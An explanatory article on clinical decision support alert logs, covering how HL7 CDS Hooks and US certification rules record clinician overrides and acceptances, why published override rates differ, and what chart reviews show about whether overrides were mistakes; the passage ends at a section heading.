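# What override and acceptance logs from clinical decision support can say about human error

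## What is recorded when a clinician accepts or overrides computer advice?

Clinical decision support is software, in or beside the electronic patient record, that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. The most familiar kind checks prescriptions. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and kidney function, and shows a warning if a rule matches. Other tools use a statistical model to estimate a patient's risk of something like sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and some recent ones use a language model to write their advice. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) cites survey data on the record systems that carry these tools, in which 99% of US hospitals and 91% of US physicians reported having a government-certified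 system in 2024.

An alert is one piece of advice shown at one moment. The clinician's logged response is an acceptance if it counts as following the advice and an override if it counts as not following it. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of alerts shown. Published rates for drug alerts are high. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies whose average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. A high override rate indicates many human errors only if the advice was good, and whether a log can show that depends on what each row contains.

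### From the order to the stored row

A hospital doctor might order the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a urinary infection in a patient who has taken warfarin, a blood thinner, for years. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, which raises the risk of bleeding. The steps from this order to a log entry are easiest to follow in CDS Hooks, a public standard for requesting advice from a service outside the record system, published by the health care data standards organisation HL7. Many hospitals run interaction checks inside the record system instead, and vendors structure their tables differently, but the steps are much the same.

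The record system sends a request to the decision support service when the doctor has entered the drug and dose and is ready to sign. The standard calls this event order-sign, and Health Samurai's *CDS Hooks API*, a vendor's documentation, places it among the last events before an order leaves draft status. The request contains a unique identifier for the call, the draft order, and the identifiers of the user and the patient. It can also include other data the service needs, such as the current medication list. According to HL7's *CDS Hooks*, the service should answer in about half a second.

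The decision support service returns its advice as a "card", which has a one-line summary, a marker of urgency and the name of its source. The card may also include suggestions, which are changes the record system can make at a click, such as deleting an antibiotic order or creating an order for a different drug. It may also list reasons the doctor can choose from when rejecting the advice. The record system then decides whether to display the card (the standard says it "may"), so the number of cards the service returns may differ from the number of alerts shown.

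The doctor can click a suggestion on the card, dismiss the card with or without a reason, or leave it alone. Suppose the doctor dismisses it, picks "will monitor as recommended" as the reason and plans extra blood tests. The order goes through, and the record system reports the outcome to the service in a short feedback message.

| Field in the HL7 feedback message | What it holds | In the warfarin case |
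|---|---|---|
| card | Unique identifier of the card | The identifier of this warning |
| outcome | "accepted" or "overridden" | overridden |
| acceptedSuggestions | Identifiers of the suggestions clicked; required if the outcome is "accepted" | absent |
| overrideReason | Optional: a coded reason, a free-text comment or both | "Will monitor as recommended" |
| outcomeTimestamp | Date and time of the user's action | The moment of dismissal |

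The message does not identify the doctor or the patient, so an analyst has to trace the card's identifier back to the original request, which includes both. A hospital's own alert table usually stores the user, patient, order, response, reason and time together, which makes this tracing unnecessary. The only time in the message is the time of the response. Without a separate record of when the card appeared on the screen, an analyst cannot distinguish a dismissal after one second from a dismissal after two minutes of reading.

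HL7's *CDSHooksFeedback*, which defines the feedback message, requires every "accepted" outcome to list at least one accepted suggestion. If a card only warns that two drugs interact and offers no suggestion, a clinician cannot accept it under the standard. A doctor who reads the warning, closes the card and cancels one of the drugs by hand can therefore still be recorded as having "overridden" it. The standard also allows a record system to send feedback on the same card several times, so the logs can contain duplicates.

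Override reasons carry some information, though they may look more informative than they are. Poly and colleagues collected the reasons that clinicians gave in 23 studies. Some clinicians disputed the alert because the medication list was out of date or the software had misread the prescription. Others accepted the warning but cited circumstances, such as a patient who had already tolerated the drug combination or the lack of a reasonable alternative. The studies also count "will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust dose as recommended" as overrides, although both appear to describe following the advice. Some clinicians chose "Other" and typed no explanation.

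These reasons are all the clinician's own account, picked from a menu in the middle of another task. "Will monitor" may reflect a sound plan or just be the quickest way to close the alert, and the logged row is the same in both cases. The menus also differ between sites because HL7 prescribes no standard set of reasons, so it is hard to pool data from several hospitals. No field records whether the advice was right for the patient, and often nobody knows that when the system writes the row.

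### Interruptive alerts, passive alerts and risk scores

The warfarin example is simple partly because the doctor took an action that the computer could record. How often doctors do this depends on the form of the alert.

An interruptive alert blocks the screen until the clinician responds. Everyone who continues working has therefore responded, even if only by closing the window. The strictest version, the hard stop, does not let the order proceed as written. Accepting a hard stop is weak evidence of what the clinician thought of the advice, because they could not refuse it.

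A passive alert, such as a banner at the top of the chart or a coloured flag beside a drug name, does not require a response. A clinician who doesn't respond may not have noticed the alert, may have read it and disagreed, or may have followed its advice in some other way. Under CDS Hooks, the record system sends no feedback when a user does not interact with a card, in part because the user might still act on the card later.

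The same clinician behaviour can produce very different override rates, depending on how ignored alerts are counted. Suppose clinicians are shown 100 passive alerts, of which they accept 10, dismiss 30 and ignore 60. The feedback messages contain only the 40 responses, 30 of which are dismissals, so the override rate is 75%. Dividing those 30 dismissals by all 100 alerts gives 30%. An analyst with access to the display log might reasonably count the ignored alerts as overrides too, which gives 90%.

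Responses to risk scores are even harder to record. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the US agency that sets certification criteria for record systems, treats most of these scores as predictive decision support. ONC's *Decision support interventions* defines this as technology that derives relationships from training data and then produces an output such as a prediction, classification or recommendation. A sepsis score of this kind may appear only in a column on the ward's patient list and update through the day, with no button to click and no particular moment at which a clinician accepts or refuses it.

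So the analyst has to define the response by choosing a threshold above which the score counts as advice, an action that counts as following it (such as ordering antibiotics) and a time limit. "Accepted" might then mean that antibiotics were ordered within three hours of the score crossing the threshold. Some of those patients looked ill enough to get antibiotics anyway, so the score may not have influenced the order. Hospitals can also turn a score into an interruptive alert with buttons to confirm or dismiss it, which produces a log much like a drug-alert log.

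With written advice, a clinician can also keep part of a suggestion and change the rest. Neither of the two outcomes in the HL7 message describes that well. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024), a guide for software developers, lists six actions a user might have taken: viewed, accepted, declined, ignored, overridden or modified the advice. To calculate an acceptance rate from such a log, an analyst must first decide which of the six count as following the advice.

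### The US certification rule

The guide's list of actions falls under 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), the federal regulation on what a certified record system must do for decision support. Certification is voluntary for developers in principle, but healthcare providers need certified systems to take part in Medicare's Promoting Interoperability Program, so the criteria apply to most of the market. According to ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), the certification requirements would let clinicians give feedback on alerts from January 1, 2025.

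The regulation, as published in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires systems to let users give electronic feedback on certain decision support and to let designated staff export that feedback in a computer-readable form. Each exported record must include at least the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date and the location, plus any comments from the user. The federal minimum therefore includes the user's identity, which the HL7 message does not, but neither has a field for whether the advice was correct.

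ONC had proposed the feedback requirement for all decision support, but the final version covers only "evidence-based" interventions, according to Drummond Group's *Unveiling Progress*. That category includes most rule-based tools and excludes models built from training data, so a sepsis score built this way can meet the certification criteria with no feedback record. The text applies the requirement to interventions that staff can switch on "in addition to" drug-drug and drug-allergy checking, so on a plain reading a developer could leave out drug-interaction alerts. Hospitals were already logging overrides of those alerts long before the rule; the oldest data in the review by Poly and colleagues date from 2000.

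Letting users give feedback also doesn't mean keeping a row for every alert. Ontada's *Submit feedback on Clinical Decision Support (CDS)*, a help page for the iKnowMed record system, shows one way to meet the requirement. The clinician clicks a question-mark icon, picks a menu entry, and submits answers to some questions in a separate window. Forms like this will probably attract people with a complaint. They may help in repairing a bad alert, but calculating a rate also requires records of the uneventful responses.

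ONC kept the feedback requirement for evidence-based interventions when it cut its certification criteria in 2026, and renumbered it (b)(11)(ii)(B). In December 2025 the agency had proposed removing 34 of its 60 criteria and revising seven. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, one revision would end the "model card" requirements for AI in the decision support criterion. The final rule, HTI-5, appeared on October 28, 2026, takes effect on December 28, 2026, and removes only 14 criteria. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the rule drops the requirements to support descriptions of how a tool was developed, funded and tested, and to manage the risks of predictive tools.

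HTI-5 also removes the reference to drug-drug and drug-allergy checking but keeps medications and allergies among the data that evidence-based tools may use. This change seems to weaken the argument for leaving interaction alerts out of the feedback requirement, although the National Law Review concludes only that interaction checking remains supported.

### Errors, opportunities and the four-cell table

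Safety engineers measure how often people fail at a task using human error probability, which is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them. If a nurse misreads 3 labels out of 1,000, the probability is 0.003. To count the errors, someone has to know which actions were errors.

A clinician can make a mistake by not following computer advice that was right for the patient (a wrong override) or by following advice that was wrong for the patient (a wrong acceptance). Advice can be pharmacologically correct and still be wrong for the patient. For example, warfarin interacts with some antibiotics, but a recommendation to cancel the antibiotic could be wrong for someone whose infection resists the alternatives and whose clotting the ward already tests every day.

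Crossing the quality of the advice with the response gives four cells:

| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | A: correct acceptance | B: wrong override | A + B (not in the log) |
| **Advice wrong** | C: wrong acceptance | D: correct override | C + D (not in the log) |
| **Total** | A + C (in the log) | B + D (in the log) | All answered alerts (in the log) |

A wrong override can happen only when the advice was right, so its probability is B / (A + B). A wrong acceptance can happen only when the advice was wrong, so its probability is C / (C + D). The log gives the column totals, A + C and B + D, but both formulas need row totals and individual cells. The log also doesn't contain the alert precision, which is the share of all alerts whose advice was right, (A + B) / (A + B + C + D).

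Two invented hospitals show that the same log totals can come from very different error rates. Each logs 1,000 answered alerts, 100 accepted and 900 overridden, an override rate of 90%. In the first, the advice was right 100 times. Clinicians accepted 80 of those alerts and overrode 20, so the probability of overriding correct advice was 20%. In the second, the advice was right 600 times. Clinicians again accepted 80 but overrode 520, so the probability was about 87%. Both hospitals also had 20 wrong acceptances, out of 900 alerts with wrong advice in the first and 400 in the second. Working out how far such totals narrow the possibilities requires algebra rather than a closer look at the log.

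The table also covers only occasions when an alert appeared. If the software shows no alert for a dangerous order and the doctor signs it, that may well be an error, but the table has no row for the order and does not include it in the opportunities counted.

Filling in the cells requires information from outside the log. The usual method is chart review, in which experts read the patient's record afterwards and judge whether the response was appropriate. In the studies that Poly and colleagues gathered, pharmacists, physicians and nurses judged overrides this way, using criteria that each study had written for its type of alert. Their judgements help divide the overridden column into B and D. Dividing the accepted column into A and C would require reviewing the charts of patients whose doctors followed the computer's advice.

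## How often are alerts overridden, and why do published rates differ?

Clinicians override most drug alerts in almost every setting where researchers have measured overrides. The exact rate is less certain, and attempts to combine the published rates have produced different estimates.

Poly and colleagues reviewed studies of 12 kinds of drug alert, in settings from intensive care units to outpatient clinics, and did not calculate a pooled average. Later reviews covered only drug-drug interaction alerts. Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues included 34 studies in *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a scoping review, which maps a literature without pooling its results. The meta-analysis *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed included 44 studies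 in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, an unreviewed preprint posted in November 2025. Only 25 of those studies reported patterns of acceptance or override, so the preprint's pooled rate is probably based on fewer than 44 studies.

| Review | Alerts covered | Studies | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poly and colleagues | 12 kinds of drug alert | 23 | 46.2% to 96.2% across studies |
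| Villa Zapata and colleagues | Drug interactions | 34 | 55% to 98% across studies |
| *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* | Drug interactions | 16 | 90% pooled (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%) |
| O'Sullivan and colleagues | Drug interactions | 44 | 79.8% pooled (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%); 55.4% to 95.7% across studies |

The two pooled rates should describe the same thing, but they are ten points apart and their confidence intervals barely overlap. The 2024 meta-analysis also had an I² of 100%. I² estimates the share of variation between studies that goes beyond chance, so a value of 100% means that the underlying rates differed. The confidence interval of 85% to 95% describes only the average across studies, so a hospital with a rate of 70% may not be unusual.

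Chance explains only a small part of the spread. The smallest study that Villa Zapata and colleagues list had 85 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 87%. Sampling error could move that figure by about seven points either way. The largest study, *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019), covers 3.1 million interaction alerts from ten US sites, so its sampling error is negligible.

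The average override rate in Wright's data also depends on how the sites are weighted. Clinicians overrode 91% of the alerts overall, but a single site supplied 46% of the alerts and had an override rate of 93%. If each site counts equally, the average drops to 87%.

### Errors in the published tables

Some of the disagreement comes from copying errors. Poly and colleagues give two override rates for a 2019 Korean study of interaction alerts, 89.4% in one table and 71.7% in another. Villa Zapata and colleagues report 13,155 overrides of 18,360 alerts for the same study, which supports the lower figure.

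Poly's tables contain a similar conflict over *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013), a study of 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. They list its override rate as 53.4% in one place and 60.0% in another. The original paper reports 14,966 overrides of 24,849 alerts, or 60.2%. Somebody probably copied the 53.4% from the wrong total, because the paper gives that figure as the share of a sample of overrides that involved the ten most common pairs of drug classes.

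Neither mistake changes the highest or lowest rate in Poly's range. The lowest rate in the preprint's range is less reliable. Villa Zapata and colleagues list what seem to be the same 24,849 primary care alerts a second time, under a different publication, with 13,766 overrides, or 55.4%, which is the lowest rate that O'Sullivan and colleagues report. The counts for the two publications differ by 1,200 overrides, and Villa Zapata's table includes no explanation for the difference.

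### Two hospitals with 4.4 million alerts

Two hospitals in Riyadh generated more alerts than Wright's ten American sites. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues analysed reports from the hospitals' alert software in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022). The software produced 4,446,730 alerts from June 2015 to December 2017, and doctors overrode 95.2% of them. All were "soft stops", meaning the doctor could continue without changing the order.

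Duplicate-drug warnings made up 79.8% of the total. Some of them came from the way doctors had to enter doses. A doctor prescribing 9 mg of warfarin might select several tablet strengths that add up to that dose, and the software could then show several duplicate-drug warnings. If the doctor dismissed them all, the log would contain several overrides for one clinical decision. The 4.2 million overrides therefore represent fewer than 4.2 million decisions, perhaps far fewer, but the number can't be determined from the published totals.

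### Alerts, orders and repeated warnings

The number of overrides per drug order is a different measure from the share of alerts overridden, and switching between them can reverse a comparison. In Riyadh, doctors overrode 97.8% of outpatient alerts and 93.6% of inpatient alerts. Per 100 drugs ordered, however, there were about 38 overrides for outpatients and 303 for inpatients, because the software showed far more alerts per order on the wards.

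Override rates also depend on whether overrides are counted per alert or per order. HealthExec's *Study*, a trade-press summary of research led by Karen Nanji of Massachusetts General Hospital, reports 82,889 overrides of 157,483 alerts on about two million medication orders. Prescribers overrode 53% of the alerts, but there were only about four overrides per 100 orders. The first rate measures how prescribers respond to a warning, while the second is more useful for estimating how often a prescription goes ahead despite one.

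Override rates also depend on how analysts count repeated warnings about one patient. Suppose a doctor renews an order every day and sees the same interaction warning each time. She dismisses it for four days while waiting for a test result, then changes the drug on the fifth. Counting each alert separately gives an override rate of 80%. An analyst who groups the five alerts into one episode and uses the final response would record one acceptance and no overrides. Another analyst might class the episode as an override because the doctor dismissed the warning at least once.

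In some systems, providers often defer alerts. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* cites earlier research in which providers initially deferred 78.1% of interruptive alerts about contraindicated or highly toxic drugs. Counting every deferral as an override produces a high rate even if many of those providers later followed the advice.

### What counts as an override

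Passive alerts often leave no click to count, so researchers have to infer the doctor's response from the order. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, studied a South Korean emergency department where warnings appeared as a line of text in the order form. Their algorithm recorded an override if the doctor completed the order without adjusting it. This meant leaving the dose-related entries unchanged for a dose warning, or ordering both drugs for an interaction warning.

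The algorithm classified 65,616 of 102,887 alerts (63.8%) as overridden by doctors. Two clinicians checked a sample of its classifications and agreed with 95% of them.

Yoo's override rate is low compared with other published rates, even though counting a lack of response as an override should raise it. This may be partly because the software checked each part of the order as the doctor entered it, so a warning could appear before the doctor had finished. Any later change to the dose could count as following the advice, even if the doctor was going to make it anyway. Yoo's rate is therefore hard to compare with rates from pop-up windows that require a response.

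Override rates also depend on which alerts a study includes. Slight and colleagues studied a system with three levels of severity and included only alerts from the middle level. At the highest level, the doctor had to stop the interacting drug before continuing, and at the lowest, the alert did not interrupt. Suppose a hospital logs 1,000 alerts that doctors can override and 200 hard stops that they cannot, and doctors override 600 alerts. The override rate is 60% without the hard stops and 50% with them.

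Override reasons allow a larger recount. Wright and colleagues sorted the reasons from their ten sites into 12 categories, three of which suggest that the clinician meant to act on the warning:

| Category of reason | Overrides |
|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 795,990 |
| Dose adjusted | 101,593 |
| Agreement, though alert was overridden | 11,969 |

Counting all of these overrides as acceptances would lower the overall override rate from 91% to 62%. That would probably count too many as acceptances, because the first category includes menu entries such as "aware of interaction", which don't commit the clinician to any action. Even so, nearly 30 percentage points of the override rate depend on how an analyst classifies menu entries.

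The same dataset has another 51,570 overrides in a category for people who were not ordering a medication. They may have been reviewing a chart or entering a drug the patient had taken in the past. One could reasonably leave these alerts out of the calculation, since there was no new prescription to reconsider.

### The mix of alert types

Two hospitals can use the same counting rules, employ clinicians who behave identically, and still report different override rates because their software shows different mixes of alerts. Suppose that clinicians at both hospitals override 95% of duplicate-drug alerts and 60% of interaction alerts. If the first hospital's software shows mostly duplicate-drug alerts and the second's shows mostly interaction alerts, the first will report a higher overall rate.

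| Per 1,000 alerts | Duplicate alerts overridden | Interaction alerts overridden | Overall override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with 80% duplicates, 20% interactions | 760 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 88% |
| Hospital with 20% duplicates, 80% interactions | 190 of 200 | 480 of 800 | 67% |

Suppose clinicians at two hospitals override 95% of duplicate alerts and 60% of other alerts. If w is the share of alerts that are duplicates, a hospital's overall override rate is 0.95w + 0.60(1 − w), or 0.60 + 0.35w. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of duplicates raises the overall rate by 3.5 points, even if clinicians' behaviour doesn't change. To remove this effect, an analyst can compare each type of alert separately or apply each hospital's rates by alert type to the same mix of alerts. With a mix of half duplicates and half other alerts, both hospitals would have an overall rate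 of 77.5%.

The lowest average override rate in the review by Poly and colleagues, 46.2%, may be low because of the types of alert it includes. It comes from a teaching hospital whose software produced six types. The review also gives separate rates for three of them, 51.9% for duplicates, 68.2% for interactions and 81.9% for allergies, all higher than the overall figure. Alsaidan and colleagues cite a rate of about 73% for those three types, from what looks like the same study. The 46.2% and 73% figures could both be correct if clinicians rarely overrode the other three types, but Poly's tables do not give the rates needed to confirm this.

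The mix of alert types affects the overall override rate less when the rates for each type are similar. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, describes two university hospitals where physicians overrode 91% of allergy alerts, 95% of interaction alerts, and 93% of the two combined. A different mix of the two types could therefore have changed the combined rate by at most about four points.

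In Riyadh, doctors overrode 94.7% of duplicate alerts, 97.3% of interaction alerts and 97.8% of dose alerts. The mix of alert types therefore doesn't explain the high overall rate. Many of the alerts were duplicates, but excluding them would raise the rate from 95.2% to 96.9%.

According to Poly's tables, clinicians in Nanji's outpatient study overrode 28.6% of duplicate alerts and 60.2% of interaction alerts, or about 39% of the two types combined. The Riyadh rate for the same two types was 95%. Duplicates made up 92% of these alerts in Riyadh, and applying that mix to Nanji's study would lower its combined rate to about 31%, widening the gap. The two systems may have used different rules for what counted as a duplicate, and a warning triggered by two tablet strengths of one drug is easy to dismiss.

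Override rates also depend on the mix of alerts within each type. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions. One combination, of two kinds of blood thinner, accounted for 49.8% of the alerts. Switching off that warning could change the hospital's override rate to anywhere from 76% to 100%, depending on how often prescribers had overridden it, even if they responded to every other alert as before.

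Restricting a comparison to interaction alerts therefore solves only part of the problem. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that hospital physicians in Medina overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts, fairly close to the 97.3% in Riyadh. Override rates at Wright's ten US sites ranged from 65% to 95%.

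Villa Zapata and colleagues suggest several causes for this kind of variation. Studies may define overrides or present alerts differently. Hospitals also choose which interactions to prioritise, and the commercial databases that supply the alert rules differ in which ones they classify as serious. The studies in their review did not report which database supplied the rules. Wright and colleagues name the record system at each site, but they published the sites' override rates under shuffled numbers to protect their anonymity, so readers cannot tell which system clinicians used at the site with the 65% rate.

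## Does the logged response match what the clinician did next?

Even an accurate override rate shows only how clinicians responded when the alert appeared. In the warfarin example, the alert log contains the dismissal and the stated reason, "will monitor as recommended". A researcher has to check the patient's chart to find out whether anyone ordered the extra blood tests, and few researchers had done so when Slight and colleagues published their primary care study in 2013.

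### Promised monitoring in primary care

Clinicians in that study accepted about 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts. Specialists had pruned the alert rules to reduce false alarms, and the study covered only interactions that the system classed as likely to cause serious injury. To override an alert, a clinician had to choose from a menu of five reasons.

Slight and colleagues randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates among those who had received at least 20 alerts. These 62 were among 1,718 prescribers, so the 496 selected overrides may not reflect how more typical prescribers behaved.

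A physician and a pharmacist first screened the drug pairs against reference databases. They judged 338 overrides (68.2%) appropriate and 158 inappropriate. Of the inappropriate overrides, 45 put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, 34 of serotonin syndrome (a dangerous reaction to excess serotonin) and 26 of heart problems such as abnormal rhythms. The study did not count how many patients were harmed.

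A pharmacist then read the charts for the 338 appropriate overrides to check whether they supported the stated reasons. A physician independently checked 80 of them, and the two agreed closely (kappa 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). The pharmacist accepted "will monitor" if someone had ordered the relevant test within a time limit, such as three days for methotrexate or three weeks for the clotting test used with warfarin. The pharmacist accepted "already tolerated" if five half-lives of the newer drug had passed (a half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a dose).

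| Reason chosen | Overrides in sample | Charts reviewed | Chart supported the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 218 | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 84 | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 78 | 63 (81%) |
| Other, with no explanation | 80 | 80 | 70 (88%) had a possible reason in the notes |

Overall, Slight and colleagues report that clinicians carried out the intended action in 214 of 338 cases (63.3%). That figure seems to combine promises with claims about the past and blank answers. Only the first two reasons in the table are promises, and clinicians kept 64 of the 156 promises they made (41%).

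The 36% for monitoring could be too high or too low. Patients on warfarin have regular clotting tests anyway, so a routine test could be counted as the monitoring the clinician promised. The three-week limit is also long when the interacting drug is a short course of antibiotics. But some patients may have been tested outside the hospital group, and their charts might not show it.

The 68.2% also seems to have depended partly on which reason the clinician picked. Every "already tolerated" override and every unexplained "other" passed the first screen, while 97 of the 218 "will monitor" overrides and 49 of the 84 "will adjust dose" overrides failed it. The study's rule sent the "tolerated" and "other" cases on for chart review, which seems to have exempted them from the test of the drug pair. Only 214 of the 496 overrides (43%) would meet a stricter standard that required both a passing drug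 pair and a reason the chart supported.

Staff physicians followed through in 47% of their reviewed cases and nurses in 83%. The nurses' figure comes from only nine people, and the comparison does not adjust for the reasons each group gave.

### Why override reasons are weak evidence

"Will monitor" is also a common override reason outside Boston, and Poly and colleagues list it among the most common in their review. In the ten-site data from Wright and colleagues, "will monitor or take precautions" accounts for 40% of the overrides that came with a reason, although only five sites offered an option of that kind. At nearly all the sites, choosing it only stored the choice. The clinician still had to order the test separately and could easily forget.

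In Wright's data, clinicians answered 84,911 interaction alerts with reasons that cannot apply to an interaction, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", because many sites used one menu for every type of drug alert. These make up about 4% of the stated reasons, and they include only the mistakes visible in the log.

Requiring doctors to give a reason produces an answer to every alert, but the answer may be uninformative. Alsaidan and colleagues studied two Riyadh hospitals where doctors had to choose a reason from a menu. The recorded reason was "physician approved override" for 43% of overrides and "no overridden reason selected" for another 38%. Doctors could also type a comment. They did so 13,461 times in 4.2 million overrides, and 68% of those comments were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

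An analyst who treated blank reasons as thoughtless overrides would probably be wrong about many of them, though. In the Boston sample, the reviewer found a possible justification for 70 of the 80 unexplained "other" overrides (88%), and 47 of those 80 patients had previously had prescriptions for both drugs. Finding some possible reason in the notes is easier than finding a specific blood test, so the 88% and the 36% in the table aren't directly comparable.

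Taking the reasons at face value leads to the opposite mistake. In the Medina hospital studied by Alanazi and colleagues, physicians promised to monitor the patient or adjust the dose in 60% of overrides. The paper concludes that the physicians were ready to deal with the consequences of around 58% of the alerts. Nobody checked the charts to see whether they kept these promises. The Boston clinicians kept fewer than half of the promises they made.

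Reviewers have also checked overrides in which the clinician called the alert inaccurate. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) covers 26,501 overrides in the intensive care units of a US academic hospital. Clinicians chose "inaccurate warning" for 268 of them, 93 of which involved the allergy, dose and interaction alerts under study. Two reviewers judged 61 of the 93 (66%) appropriate. These were 40 of the 48 allergy overrides, 21 of the 30 dose overrides and none of the 15 interaction overrides.

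The zero for interactions may be partly due to the menu's wording. The reviewers called an override inappropriate if the drug pair put the patient at any risk of harm, however rare. A doctor might have chosen "inaccurate warning" to mean that the risk was unimportant for a patient under constant monitoring, but the log would look the same if the doctor meant that the software was wrong. Here too, clinicians rarely acted on the reason they gave. They called 48 allergy warnings inaccurate but corrected the allergy entry during the intensive care stay in only one case, so the same warnings could easily appear again.

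### Acceptance without action

Clinicians can also accept an alert without taking the advised action. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* describes an alert that advised prescribing a beta-blocker, a heart drug. The paper defines an alert as "adopted" if the clinician did not dismiss it outright. Clinicians adopted 66 of 106 alerts (62%) but prescribed the drug after 15 (14%). Counting every adopted alert as a prescription would overstate the number of prescriptions more than fourfold.

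*Impact of an electronic antibiotic time-out best practice alert on antibiotic use* found similarly unreliable responses to an alert that asked hospital prescribers to reconsider an antibiotic. Their actions matched the option they had selected only 56% of the time. They typically had the alert open for five seconds, and their most common first response was "remind me in 10 minutes". Senior physicians followed through more often than residents (63% against 49%), so the low rate among Boston's staff physicians doesn't seem to reflect a general pattern among senior physicians.

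*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined, click by click, the gap between accepting an alert and acting on it. The alert appeared when a primary care doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure. The doctor had to accept, defer or override it before continuing. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and deferred 14.6%, leaving about a quarter accepted.

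Accepting the alert moved the suggested orders into a basket, where the doctor still had to sign them. Doctors signed 33% of the orders to start an ACE inhibitor (a blood pressure drug) and 12% of the orders to change its dose. They placed an order for the suggested blood test in the basket after 28.2% of alerts and signed 32.5% of those orders, so about 9% of alerts led directly to a signed test order.

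In four cases, a patient told the doctor about an order that the doctor had apparently signed by mistake. One patient had noticed that the medication list included a blood pressure drug they had never taken.

### Late, delegated and unlogged action

The same trial produced the reverse error, in which doctors overrode the alert and then did what it advised. Among patients whose doctors saw the alerts, 49.9% received an action in line with the advice, far more than the signed orders would account for. Samal and colleagues infer that doctors placed many of these orders outside the alert. In the comparison group, where the software stored its advice without showing it, the figure was 34.6%, so much of the action would probably have happened without the alerts.

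The alert appeared before the doctor had seen the patient, which helps explain the delay. In 89% of overrides, the doctor chose a reason that named a next step, such as repeating the blood pressure measurement, reviewing the chart or talking to the patient. Some comments, such as "done" and "already discussed", suggest that the doctor had already acted.

Doctors sometimes have to override an alert before they can follow its advice. According to Wright and colleagues, some record systems let a doctor cancel the new drug from the alert window but not the drug the patient already takes. A doctor who wants to keep the new drug and stop the old one has to override the alert, then remember to stop the old one afterward.

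A colleague may also take the action. One category of override reasons at Wright's sites, with 52,886 overrides, included "defer to pharmacist" and "defer to primary physician". The record systems did not necessarily pass the message on, and the sites supplied only total counts, so nobody could check whether the pharmacist or physician acted.

*Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracks what primary care providers did after opening passive alerts, using logs that record which parts of a chart a user opens and changes. Providers took some related action on the same day or the next after 538 of 799 opened alerts (67%). The result depends heavily on what counts as related. After alerts that recommended a medication, 78% of providers' responses included a general action in the record, but only 49% included an action specific to medication.

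*An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation* reports a similar measure for advice on setting ventilators. Staff followed 48% of 3,281 recommendations within a set time. In any such study, a short time limit misses late action, while a long one includes changes that staff made for other reasons.

The opposite error can occur when a doctor cancels an order and then enters it again, because the log may show an acceptance although the patient still gets the drug. One remedy is to link the attempts. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* counted successive alerts as one order if they involved the same patient, drug and doctor. That rule would miss a re-entry by a colleague. Its data also had no link between a cancelled drug and its replacement, so it counted the replacement as a separate order.

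Suppose a hospital shows clinicians 100 alerts. They accept 20, dismiss 60 and leave 20 unanswered. The hospital counts unanswered alerts as overrides, so its override rate is 80%. Someone then checks the charts and reclassifies each alert by whether anyone followed the advice.

| What the chart shows | Alerts | Logged as | Override rate after this correction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor cancelled the order, then entered it again unchanged | 5 | Acceptance | 85% |
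| Doctor dismissed the alert, then followed the advice the next day | 10 | Override | 70% |
| Doctor dismissed the alert, and a pharmacist made the change | 6 | Override | 74% |
| Doctor left the alert unanswered but made the change | 8 | Override | 72% |

Making all four corrections lowers the rate to 61%. Re-entered orders can also add rows to the log. If each of the five triggers a new alert that the doctor dismisses, the log contains 85 overrides of 105 alerts. The resulting rate of 81% hides most of the problem.

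Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. With five re-entered orders and five late changes, the override rate would stay at 80% even though ten of the 100 rows were wrong. These errors may not matter to a hospital tracking its overall rate, but they matter to anyone looking for individual mistakes. A reviewer who samples only overrides will miss the five re-entered orders, because the log lists them as acceptances.

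## How many overrides were mistakes when reviewers checked the charts?

In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, chart reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, and most of the results were above 60%. Most of the overrides they checked were therefore probably not mistakes. But the share judged appropriate varies widely with the type of alert and the reviewers' rules, and it doesn't measure how likely a clinician is to override good advice.

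### From a sample of overrides to a verdict

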